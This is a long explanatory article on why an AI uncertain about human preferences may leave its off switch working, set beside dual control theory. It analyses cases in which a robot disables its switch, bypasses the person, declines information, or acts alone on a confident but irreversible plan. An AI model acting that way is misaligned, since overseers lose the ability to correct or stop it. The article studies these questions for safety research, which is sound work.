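# Deference under uncertainty about human preferences, compared with dual control

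## Two problems of acting while uncertain

A machine defers to a person when it proposes an action and leaves the decision to her. Since 2016, one line of research in artificial intelligence has explained why a machine might do this without a built-in rule of obedience. The machine's task is to serve the person's preferences, but it does not know exactly what they are, and her decision is evidence about them. Engineers had already studied a similar problem, dual control, for more than half a century. Dual control, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced in 1960, is the control of a partly unknown system through actions that both steer the system and affect what the controller learns about it. The deferring machine is uncertain about a person rather than the system it controls, but like a dual controller, it must act before resolving its uncertainty and can choose actions that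 reduce it.

### A robot and its off switch

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing considered keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". This works only if people can still reach the switch. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its switch, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from Turing's remark and the coffee example, which comes from co-author Stuart Russell, and presents a small model to examine the argument.

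The robot in the model works for a person who cannot write down her preferences completely. Its goal is to do whatever is good for her, but at first it does not know exactly what that is. Suppose it finds a box of old papers in her house and could throw them out. It can do so immediately and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which leaves the papers where they are. Or it can defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting for her to allow it or stop it.

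To compare such options, decision theorists give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person concerned. In this example, clearing the box is worth +10 if the owner wants the space and −10 if she treasures the papers, and leaving it alone is worth 0. (The figures and all the arithmetic on this example were made for this reference.) Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting the space, the expected utility of clearing the box is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. This is higher than the 0 for leaving it alone, so a robot that has to choose alone and maximises expected utility will throw the papers out, with a 30% chance of doing harm.

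The figure of 0.7 is a prior belief, the one that the robot holds before a given piece of evidence comes in. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior belief, the one that the robot should hold afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. Say the robot asks the owner's sister, who judges such things correctly eight times in ten, whichever way the truth lies. If she answers that the papers can go, the probability that the owner wants the space rises from 0.7 to about 0.90. If she answers that they should stay, it falls to about 0.37, and leaving the box alone becomes the better choice. Revising beliefs in this way, one observation after another, is Bayesian updating.

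### A controller and a machine it does not know

In control theory, the plant is the system to be controlled, such as a furnace, an aircraft or a chemical process, and its state is the set of quantities that describe its condition at a given moment. The controller is the device or program that chooses the plant's inputs. In feedback control, the controller measures what the plant does and bases the next input on the measurement, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room.

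A thermostat can rely on the heater to warm the room. Control is harder when the designer does not know how strongly the plant will respond, or even in which direction. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the early motivation for adaptive control to autopilots for high-performance aircraft. These aircraft flew in such a wide range of conditions that a controller with fixed settings could work in only a small part of it. Not knowing the direction of the response is worse, because a correction with the wrong sign drives the plant further from its target. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, points out that if an unstable plant may respond either way, no linear controller with fixed settings can be relied on even to stabilise it.

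What the controller finds out depends on what it does. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use perhaps the simplest possible plant to show this:

next state = a × (present state) + b × (input) + random noise.

The controller knows a and can read the state exactly, but it has only a prior belief about the gain b, the strength and direction of the plant's response. Let that belief be a bell curve with variance σ² (a measure of how spread out it is), let the noise have variance Q, and call the input u. After one step, Bayes' rule gives a new variance of σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q). An input of 0 leaves the variance unchanged, so the controller learns nothing about b. If σ² and Q are both 1, an input of 1 halves the variance and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

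### What an observation is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by deciding after an observation instead of before. Both problems depend on this quantity, and its basic theorem came out of a dispute about probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Someone betting on a horse may know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or may know much more. On the view Ayer was attacking, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, which leaves open why the bettor should use the one based on more evidence.

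In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good considered an agent who maximises expected utility and can make a free observation before choosing among a set of acts. He proved that observing first gives at least as much expected utility as choosing at once, and strictly more unless the same act would be best whatever the agent observed.

The reason is simple. An agent who looks first can pick a different act for each result, while one who does not look must pick a single act to cover them all, and the first agent could always copy the second. In symbols, let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the observation has result k. Then

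Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

On the left the agent chooses the best act separately for each result, and on the right once for all.

In the example of the papers, choosing at once is worth 4. A sister who was always right would raise that to 0.7 × 10 = 7, since the robot would clear the box exactly when the owner wanted it cleared, so her answer would be worth 3. A sister who is right eight times in ten raises it to 5, so her answer is worth 1. If she were right only six times in ten, her answer would be worth nothing, because the robot's posterior would remain above one half even after she said the papers should stay, and it would still do best to clear the box. These values are averages calculated before she answers. The sister who is right eight times in ten will still sometimes persuade the robot to keep papers that the owner wanted cleared, and Good's theorem does not rule that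 out.

The theorem holds only if observing does not itself lower the agent's utility or change the events on which the success of its acts depends. The agent must also be sure of updating correctly on what it observes. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 2022, though the article dates from 1989) credits the result to both L. J. Savage and Good for agents who learn propositions with certainty and update on them by Bayes' rule, and extends it to uncertain evidence. The guarantee fails if the robot updates incorrectly, even when asking for advice does not itself lower its utility. For example, if it treats the sister who is right six times in ten as infallible and does whatever she advises, its expected utility drops from 4 to 3. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and looks for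 the fault in the presuppositions of the proof.

Torsell lists forerunners of Good's theorem, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Savage's 1954 book. Good also worked within Savage's decision theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument for deferring "exactly analogous" to Good's theorem, with the person's decision in place of the free observation.

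### Learning from past data and planning for future data

A controller can learn without estimating how useful an observation will be. Annaswamy and Fradkov quote a 1957 definition of an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. An early method of this kind, the MIT rule of 1958, compares the plant's output with the desired output and adjusts a controller parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error, faster when the error is large. The rule responds to errors that have already occurred and has no term for what a different input now might reveal later.

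Klenske and Hennig distinguish adaptive control, which considers only past observations, from dual control, which also takes future ones into account. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) drew the same distinction in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, where a feedback controller uses past measurements and a closed-loop controller also anticipates future ones. A closed-loop controller has a probability distribution over those future measurements, so before acting it can calculate how much they are likely to improve its later inputs, and how that improvement depends on its current input. This is the calculation in Good's theorem, except that gathering the information can now do harm, because the input that reveals the gain also moves the plant, perhaps in an unwanted direction. The controller therefore has to balance probing (acting partly to learn) against caution (acting less strongly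 because the effect is uncertain).

Planning for information helps when ordinary operation would not supply it, as one of the cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated shows. A constant push drove a plant away from its target, the controller had two periods in which to act, and its prior belief about the gain was centred on zero. A controller that treated its best estimate as the truth applied no input, because with a gain of zero inputs have no effect. It therefore learned nothing about the gain and applied no input in the second period either. Its average cost over 10,000 runs was 24.10. The closed-loop controller applied a substantial first input and used the response to estimate the gain roughly for the second period, which reduced the average cost to 18.70. The best first input that Bar-Shalom and Tse found by search reduced it to 17.60. In their six other cases the closed-loop controller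 had no consistent advantage over simpler rivals. They attributed this partly to the short horizon and partly to "accidental learning", in which ordinary control disturbed the plant enough to reveal something about the gain.

### From Feldbaum to the off-switch game

Feldbaum set out the theory in four articles in the Moscow journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika*. The first, *Dual control theory. I* (1960), compared the basic problems of communication theory with those of automatic control and introduced the idea of dual control. The last, *Dual control theory. IV* (1961), derived a general algorithm for the optimal strategy when the plant has memory and several inputs and outputs. His clearest short description is in the abstract of *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), which describes combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive ones that bring the plant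 to the required state.

The work on off switches began separately. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent meet five conditions: it shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed, does not prevent the press, does not cause the press, builds only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its normal work. They knew of no utility function that met all five conditions, which Nayebi (2026) still uses to define corrigibility. Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about utility would solve the problem, because a system can be unsure what satisfies people and still resist those who want to correct how it finds out.

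Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took up the idea that Soares and colleagues had doubted. In 2016 they published the general model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), later also called the assistance game. The robot and the person share one reward function, a numerical measure of how well things go for the person, but only the person knows it. They released the off-switch game the same year and presented it at a conference in 2017. In this game, the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working as long as it is unsure what the person wants and the person chooses well enough.

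That reason to defer depends on what the robot can learn from her decision, and eventually there may be nothing left to learn. Control engineers are familiar with this situation and don't consider it a problem. Once Rantzer's controller has enough data, it stops adding random variation to its inputs and acts on its estimate, because further experiments would make control worse without providing new information. But people also want an off switch to work when the robot is confident, especially when it is confident and mistaken. If the robot defers in order to learn, it may have no reason to defer in those cases.

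## Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch working

The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the value the robot expects for the person if it leaves the decision to her, minus the value it expects for her from the best choice it could make alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate Δ for a one-round game with one plan and one person. The game is simple enough to show where the incentive comes from and what would remove it.

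### Three moves and their payoffs

Let U be the plan's utility to the person if the robot carries it out. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Leaving things as they are again has utility 0, so a harmful plan has a negative U. The robot moves first, and the table gives the payoffs of its three options.

| The robot's move | Payoff if she would allow the plan | Payoff if she would stop it |
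|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | U | 0 |

Her opinion affects the payoff only if the robot proposes the plan, since acting at once bypasses her.

U depends on facts as well as on the human's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know her utility function exactly but lack a fact she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. A robot that is uncertain about such facts is therefore also uncertain about U.

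Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U to her, and let E[ ] stand for the expected value according to the robot's beliefs. Acting is then worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth E[π(U)U], because the cases in which she stops the robot contribute nothing. The incentive to defer is therefore

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the same result as taking the smaller of the two differences, so the formula can also take this form:

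Δ = min( E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] ).

The first term is the advantage of deferring over acting. It comes from the cases in which she stops the robot, and it increases when she stops a bad plan and decreases when she stops a good one. The second term is the advantage of deferring over switching off, which comes from the cases in which she lets the plan go ahead. Deferring is the best move only if both terms are positive.

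In standard planning models, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward can replace all the candidate reward functions with their average and behave exactly as before. Likewise, the robot's choice between acting and switching itself off depends only on the mean of U. The value of deferring depends on the whole distribution, because the human's decision varies with U.

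That last condition is essential. Suppose the robot believed the person would switch it off with a fixed probability, whatever the plan was worth. If the plan goes ahead with probability p, deferring is worth pE[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching itself off, and E[U], the value of acting immediately, so deferring can never beat the better of those two options.

### A person who always chooses well

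Call the person rational if she allows the plan whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Then she stops exactly the harmful plans, and the second formula for Δ becomes

Δ = min( E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) ),

where the bar means "given that". The first term is the average harm of a harmful plan multiplied by the probability that the plan is harmful. The second is the average benefit of a good plan multiplied by the probability that it is good. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot gives some probability to both possibilities, both terms are above zero and deferring is strictly better. This is Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

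The theorem can also be proved without averaging over the possible values of U. Acting yields U, switching off yields 0, and deferring to a rational person yields the larger of the two. So deferring does at least as well as either, whatever U turns out to be.

In the example of the papers, where the value is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, the smaller term is 0.3 × 10 = 3. This equals the value of asking a sister who is always right, as expected from the analogy with Good's theorem.

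Stuart Russell gave a fuller example in a 2019 book, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through it and adds a variation. Rob, an artificial assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be any value between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. She refuses with probability 0.4, and the utility is then 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

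In Neth's variation, Rob's belief is uniform between −10 and 90, so he is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still does better to ask, but only by 0.5. Both ranges are 100 units wide, so by the usual measure of spread Rob is as uncertain as before. His incentive to ask is smaller because fewer of the possible values are below zero, and those that are negative are closer to zero. The game also assumes that asking has no downside for Alice. If the lost time or annoyance reduced her utility by more than half a unit, Rob would do better to book without asking.

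Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly use a bell-shaped (normal, or Gaussian) belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance. Write φ for the height of the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ for the area under it to the left of a given point. The expected value of the larger of U and 0 is then μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). Subtracting the value of the robot's best choice alone, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 if it is not, gives

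Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

The factor Φ(−|μ|/σ) is the probability that the robot would choose wrongly if it chose alone. The table, calculated for this reference, gives the result for a plan with an expected utility of 1.

| σ | Probability that the plan is harmful | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 1.396 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 |
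| 0.5 | 0.023 | 1 | 1.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.00003 | 1 | 1.0000018 | 0.0000018 |

For a given σ, the incentive is largest when μ is 0, where it is about 0.4σ, and it falls symmetrically as μ moves away from 0. If μ is negative, a robot choosing alone would switch itself off. A robot that can consult a person still has a reason to propose the plan, because the person may know that the plan is better than the robot expects and approve it.

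### A person who makes mistakes

People don't always choose what is best for them, and this matters most to a robot that is sure of itself. Suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth exactly u. The second formula for Δ then reduces to

Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) if u is positive, and Δ = uπ(u) if u is negative.

Both expressions are at most zero, and each equals zero only if the person is certain to choose correctly. Therefore, by Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with no uncertainty is indifferent about deferring to someone who never errs and does better not to defer to anyone who might. Their preprint assigns the two expressions to the opposite signs of u, apparently by mistake. Under that assignment, Δ could never be negative and the corollary would fail.

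To see what happens when the robot is unsure and the person is fallible, they model her as "noisily rational", which means that she errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how prone she is to error. When β is near 0 she chooses rationally, and when it is very large her choices are close to random. With β = 1, she allows a plan worth 1 about 73% of the time and a plan worth 5 more than 99% of the time.

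Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer to a fallible person when the robot's belief is a bell curve. Its proof rests on an identity for normal distributions: for a smooth function f with slope f′, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. Taking π for f gives the value of deferring as μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, and subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, and the value is already σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π]. In both cases the factor that multiplies |μ| is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done alone, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a correction. Hence

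Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

The first term is what her judgement adds. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, σ², and with E[π′], the average rate at which her approval becomes more likely as the plan gets better. If she tended to block the better plans, this rate would be negative and deferring could never be the best move. For a noisily rational person, the rate equals E[π(1 − π)]/β, so it is small if she is very prone to error. It is also small if the robot can predict her answer almost perfectly, since it then learns little from her answer. The second term is what the robot would lose by deferring if her interventions were unrelated to the plan's quality. Each time she overruled it, it would lose the |μ| it expected to gain from its own choice.

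A calculation made for this reference compares the two terms. It assumes that the person misjudges U by a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 and allows the plan if her estimate is positive. For a plan with μ = 1 and σ = 2, the first term is about 0.65 and the second 0.33, so Δ is about 0.32, less than the 0.396 for a rational person. With σ = 1 instead, the terms are 0.220 and 0.240, so Δ is −0.020 and the robot does better to act without asking her.

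Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. It is clear what the car should do, so σ is small. The probability of a correction is high because the toddler might press the button at any time. But the presses have almost nothing to do with how well the car is driving, so E[π′] is close to zero. If something were wrong with the driving, the toddler would be unlikely to understand the problem or respond well to it. The car should withhold the switch because the toddler has a limited ability to reason about the situation, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that this reason would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

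When Δ is negative, the robot acts at once if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. If μ is 0, it does best to defer to any noisily rational person, however error-prone, because her interventions then do not lower the expected payoff and may carry some information.

Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's belief is bell-shaped. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) wanted a result without this restriction. They also objected that a game with an irrational player falls outside ordinary game theory. They replaced the fallible person with a player who is either rational, and maximises her utility, or "anti-rational", and minimises it. With only two options, every mistake is a choice of the worse one, so a person who is right with probability p behaves like a player who is rational with probability p and anti-rational otherwise.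 Since the robot wants what is good for her, it has no conflict with the rational type, and its game against the anti-rational type is zero-sum.

The robot then needs only five numbers. They are the probability that U is at least 0, the average of U when it is (e₊), the average of U when it is negative (e₋), and the probability that she chooses correctly in each of these cases (r₊ and r₋). Following the proof that Wängberg and colleagues give, since the theorem as they print it has r₋ where 1 − r₋ belongs, deferring is worth

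P(U ≥ 0) × r₊ × e₊ + P(U < 0) × (1 − r₋) × e₋.

The robot does better to act than to defer when the good plans she would block are worth more, on average, than the harm she would prevent. If the owner of the papers chooses correctly with probability r, deferring is worth 10r − 3 and clearing the box at once is worth 4. The robot should therefore defer to her only if r is above 0.7, the probability that its own guess is right. (This comparison, like the next one, is this reference's own.)

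The five numbers give the exact value of deferring only if her mistakes are equally common for large and small stakes of the same sign. Suppose good plans are worth either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and she approves those worth 1 half the time and those worth 9 every time. Deferring is then worth 4.75 when the plan is good, but the formula multiplies her average reliability, 0.75, by the average stake, 5, which gives 3.75. The formula underestimates the value of deferring to someone who is more careful when more is at stake.

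### Learning from her choices before deciding

In all these versions the robot has its belief about U from the start. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot form that belief from what the person tells it. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message before the other acts. Here the person sends a record of choices she has made, and the robot uses it to estimate her utility function, then acts, does nothing or defers. Benavoli and his colleagues also object to the anti-rational type, because a person who sets out to minimise her own utility is a strange model of someone who makes mistakes.

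In the running example, a robot has to learn how much butter a person likes in her risotto, on a scale from 1 to 9. It learns from comparisons, for example that she prefers 6.5 over 3.5 and 7 over 5. Error-free comparisons like these reveal only the order of her preferences. To calculate Δ, the robot also needs to know how much better one recipe is than another, and this must come partly from its prior belief.

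In this model, a random error distorts each of the utilities the person compares, so she chooses reliably between very different recipes but almost at random between nearly equal ones. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is always optimal for an uncertain robot and never worse than the alternatives for a certain one. Deferring to a fallible person is never optimal for a certain robot, and whether it is optimal for an uncertain one depends on the numbers. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deferring to a fallible person to be optimal. They reach the same conclusion for a person whose mistakes aren't random, but who can't tell two options apart when their utilities differ by less than some threshold.

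The case for deferring is weaker if the person loses a little utility each time she has to send a message. A robot that is certain of her preferences will then bypass even a perfectly rational person, because asking her would reduce her utility without changing the decision. An uncertain robot will defer only if the gain it expects exceeds that loss. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values her off switch should not penalise the robot for consulting her.

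Benavoli and colleagues also simulated the robot's decision 1,000 times. In each run they drew a random utility function, generated 30 error-prone choices from it, and let the robot estimate the function in four ways. Three methods kept some account of the remaining uncertainty. The fourth, which they compare to an ordinary neural network, kept only the most probable estimate, and the robot using it never deferred. The proof already implies this result, and the utility functions came from the same family that the robot assumed in its prior, so the simulation illustrates the theorem without testing its assumptions. They acknowledge that the person and the robot are unlikely to share a known prior in real applications, and they leave the effect of the prior to later work.

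In interpreting the result, they also treat any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, but a robot might act without asking and still stop when told to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two by giving the robot four moves, including blocking its own shutdown, and by making the shutdown command part of the person's message.

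### When an uncertain robot might not defer

Neth questions how much the result guarantees. Theorem 1 assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and that the person's answer reveals whether the plan is good for her. The analogy with Good's theorem also assumes that the robot is sure to update correctly on what it learns. Neth argues that real AI systems may fail to meet any of these assumptions.

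Some theories of rational choice drop the first assumption. In risk-weighted expected utility, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such an agent can prefer not to receive free information, because the information might mislead it. In a version of the papers example calculated for this reference, the robot gives only a 10% probability to the owner wanting the space, and her sister is right 96 times in 100. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would leave the box alone without asking, and its expected gain from asking the sister and following her advice is 0.6. A risk-weighted robot values a plan by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. If the sister said the papers could go, this robot would clear the box. But before asking, it values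 the plan of asking her and following her advice at −0.61, compared with 0 for leaving the box alone, so it prefers not to ask.

Agents with imprecise beliefs, who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, can also turn down information. Neth considers both departures reasonable for an AI designer to make. Many people care about risk and ambiguity and might want machines that share their attitudes. One reply is that designers should avoid such systems if they are dangerous, but Neth considers giving them up a significant loss.

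The assumption about updating is also hard to satisfy. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and Neth cites results showing that approximating it is intractable too. A sufficiently advanced system would also model itself as a physical machine whose updating might go wrong. Any nonzero probability of such an error creates some situation in which refusing information maximises expected utility.

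A defender can answer much of this from the structure of the game. Deferring to a rational person whose decision takes effect automatically gives the larger of U and 0 in every possible case. A risk-weighted robot therefore has no reason to refuse, and in the example above it would value asking the owner herself at +0.1 if she were always right. A robot with imprecise beliefs finds deferring at least as good as not deferring under every probability in its range. A robot that doubts its own updating doesn't need to update, because the person's decision determines what happens. Neth notes that the argument depends on whether the person's answer takes effect automatically. If it does, the remaining danger is that the answer doesn't match her preferences.

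This is the subject of his other objection. Rob may mishear Alice over a noisy channel, or she may lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Let her answer be misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel, and take the belief that ranges from −10 to 90. Misleading answers now block bookings worth 45 on average and let through others worth −5, so asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

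Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob does better not to ask if ε exceeds about 1.2%. With the original belief, from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should still ask if up to about 30% of Alice's answers are misleading (this reference's arithmetic). The more confident Rob is that Alice would like the hotel, the lower the error rate must be for asking to be the better choice. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, Rob does better to act alone if it is confident enough.

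The threshold of 1.2% also depends on which answers go wrong. In Neth's example, Alice is as likely to refuse by mistake a hotel she would love as one she would barely enjoy. Suppose instead that she always answers wrongly when the hotel is worth between −5 and 5 to her, and correctly otherwise. A tenth of her answers are then wrong, but asking is still worth 40.25, more than booking at once (again this reference's arithmetic). A noisily rational person's errors roughly fit this pattern, but a faulty microphone's do not, because they don't depend on how much the hotel is worth to her.

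Deferring also differs from learning, because a robot that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal. With ε at 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever Alice said. Her refusal would raise the probability that she doesn't want the hotel from 10% to about 84% (calculated here from Neth's figures). Rob would still book, because it expects her to gain 45 if the refusal was misleading and to lose only 5 if it was sincere.

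*Revisiting the shutdown problem* offers defenders a way to strengthen her answer. The 2026 paper argues that human interference is a credible signal that continuing could be catastrophic, especially if people can express how strongly they object, and that an agent that cares about their preferences is unlikely to ignore it. An emphatic refusal could change Rob's estimate of how bad the booking might be, as well as how likely it is to be bad. The size of the change depends on Rob's prior. In this example, the prior gives no probability to anything worse than −10, so nothing Alice says could persuade Rob that the booking would be a disaster.

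Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, use that source to learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes deference depend on the robot's other sources of information and on how well its probabilities match the facts.

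Another reply to Neth is that a robot should not always defer to someone who may be sending misleading signals. Theorem 2 already implies this, and Neth agrees that Rob acts rationally by its own beliefs. He objects that those beliefs might be badly wrong. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a person's preferences correctly, because the robot would defer to her anyway. If her signals can mislead it, however, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over her preferences, and Neth expects a correct prior to be as hard to specify as a correct reward function. He allows that such a robot might still defer most of the time. But he considers a robot that is quite confident in a plan to stop climate change, where the plan would permanently turn the sky orange. If it went ahead without asking, people might be unable to undo the result.

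## How a dual controller trades performance against learning

In the off-switch game, the robot moves once and the person supplies the information, whereas a dual controller acts many times and has to get information from the plant through its own inputs. Feldbaum's theory expresses an input's effects on control and on learning as losses, so the controller can compare them.

### Making the unknown part of the state

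In Feldbaum's formulation, the plant's unknown parameters become part of its state. The controller cannot measure them, so it keeps a probability distribution over them, called the belief state. The belief state and the measured physical state together form what control theorists call the hyperstate. Each input moves the plant and may also change the belief state.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a very small plant with this property:

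y = bu + noise.

Here u is the input, y is the output and b is the unknown gain. Suppose the controller wants y to be close to a target w and pays the squared error (y − w)² in each period. It believes that b follows a bell curve with mean b̂ and variance p, and the noise has variance 1. Nothing physical carries over from one period to the next, so only the belief connects them. After each measurement, Bayes' rule gives a new mean, and the variance changes as in the earlier example of an unknown gain:

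b̂′ = b̂ + pu(y − b̂u) / (1 + pu²),

p′ = p / (1 + pu²).

The new variance depends on the input but not on the measurement, so the controller can calculate it before acting. It can't calculate the new estimate in advance, but it can calculate the estimate's distribution, which is normal with mean b̂ and variance p − p′. The more informative the input, the further the estimate is likely to move.

Let Vₙ(b̂, p) be the lowest expected total cost over n remaining periods, starting from the belief (b̂, p). Then

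Vₙ(b̂, p) = minᵤ { E[(y − w)²] + E[Vₙ₋₁(b̂′, p′)] }, with V₀ = 0.

This is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) dates his dynamic programming to 1957, three years before dual control. The first term is the cost of the input in the current period. The second is the expected cost of all later periods, given what the controller will have learned by then. Solving the equation backwards gives the best input for the last period, then for the one before, and so on to the present.

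### Certainty-equivalent, cautious and dual control

For this plant, the expected cost of a single period is

E[(y − w)²] = (b̂u − w)² + pu² + 1.

The first term is the squared error that would remain, apart from noise, if the estimate were exactly right. The second comes from uncertainty about the gain and grows with the input, because the input multiplies any error in the estimate. The 1 comes from the noise, which no input can reduce.

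A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if b̂ were the true gain. It ignores the second term and applies u = w/b̂. A cautious controller minimises the whole expected cost of the period. Setting the derivative, 2b̂(b̂u − w) + 2pu, to zero gives

u = b̂w / (b̂² + p).

This is the certainty-equivalent input multiplied by b̂²/(b̂² + p), a factor that is close to 0 when the variance p is large compared with the square of the estimate b̂. As p shrinks to 0, the two laws become the same, even if the estimate is wrong.

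A dual controller minimises the sum of both terms of the Bellman equation. Ritschel (2026) points out in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* that its input in the last period is the cautious one, because there is no later decision to learn for. In earlier periods, it may accept a higher immediate cost to estimate the gain more accurately later.

When w = 1, b̂ = 0.5 and p = 1, the certainty-equivalent input is 2 and the cautious input is 0.4. The table, calculated for this report, compares these two inputs with three others. Its last column assumes that the controller acts cautiously in the next period.

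| First input | Expected cost now | Variance of the gain afterwards | Expected cost of the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.4 (cautious) | 1.80 | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| 0.51 (dual, two periods) | 1.82 | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| 1.27 (see below) | 2.75 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| 2 (certainty-equivalent) | 5.00 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

The certainty-equivalent controller performs badly at first, because a gain one standard deviation away from 0.5 puts the output off by 2. But it learns the most, even though it isn't designed to. The cautious controller has the lowest immediate loss but learns little. With two periods to go, the dual controller applies an input of 0.51 instead of the cautious controller's 0.4, which reduces the total loss by only about 0.014.

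Probing is more valuable when the controller has longer to use what it learns. Suppose ten periods follow the first input, and the controller uses what it learned from that input in all of them but learns nothing more. The best first input is then about 1.27, roughly three times the cautious one, and it lowers the expected total from 19.3 to 17.9. The certainty-equivalent first input, with an expected total of 18.9, now also does better than the cautious one. A true dual controller would keep learning during those ten periods, so these totals are only an illustration.

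### Why exact solutions are rare

Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, describes the optimal solution as fairly easy to characterise but numerically demanding. The small plant already shows the difficulty. With one period left, the lowest expected cost is

V₁(b̂, p) = 1 + w²p / (b̂² + p).

To find V₂, the controller averages this expression over every estimate it might hold next, then chooses the input that minimises the total. The average has no elementary formula. Finding V₃ requires averaging the result of that minimisation, and so on. Wang and colleagues note that the recursion generally has no closed-form solution even for this plant, and that the literature mostly offers approximate, numerical or asymptotic solutions.

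For one unknown gain, a computer can tabulate V on a grid of values of b̂ and p. But the table grows very quickly with the number of unknowns, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. For a plant with three measured state variables and six unknown parameters, a bell-shaped belief about the parameters has six means, six variances and 15 covariances, so the hyperstate has 30 numbers. With only ten grid values for each, the table would need 10³⁰ entries (this reference's count). Bar-Shalom and Tse report that their approximate method took about 45 seconds on a 1970s computer to run a 20-period problem with a three-dimensional state and six unknown parameters. If the belief isn't bell-shaped, a mean and a covariance matrix may not be enough to describe it, and the hyperstate can grow further.

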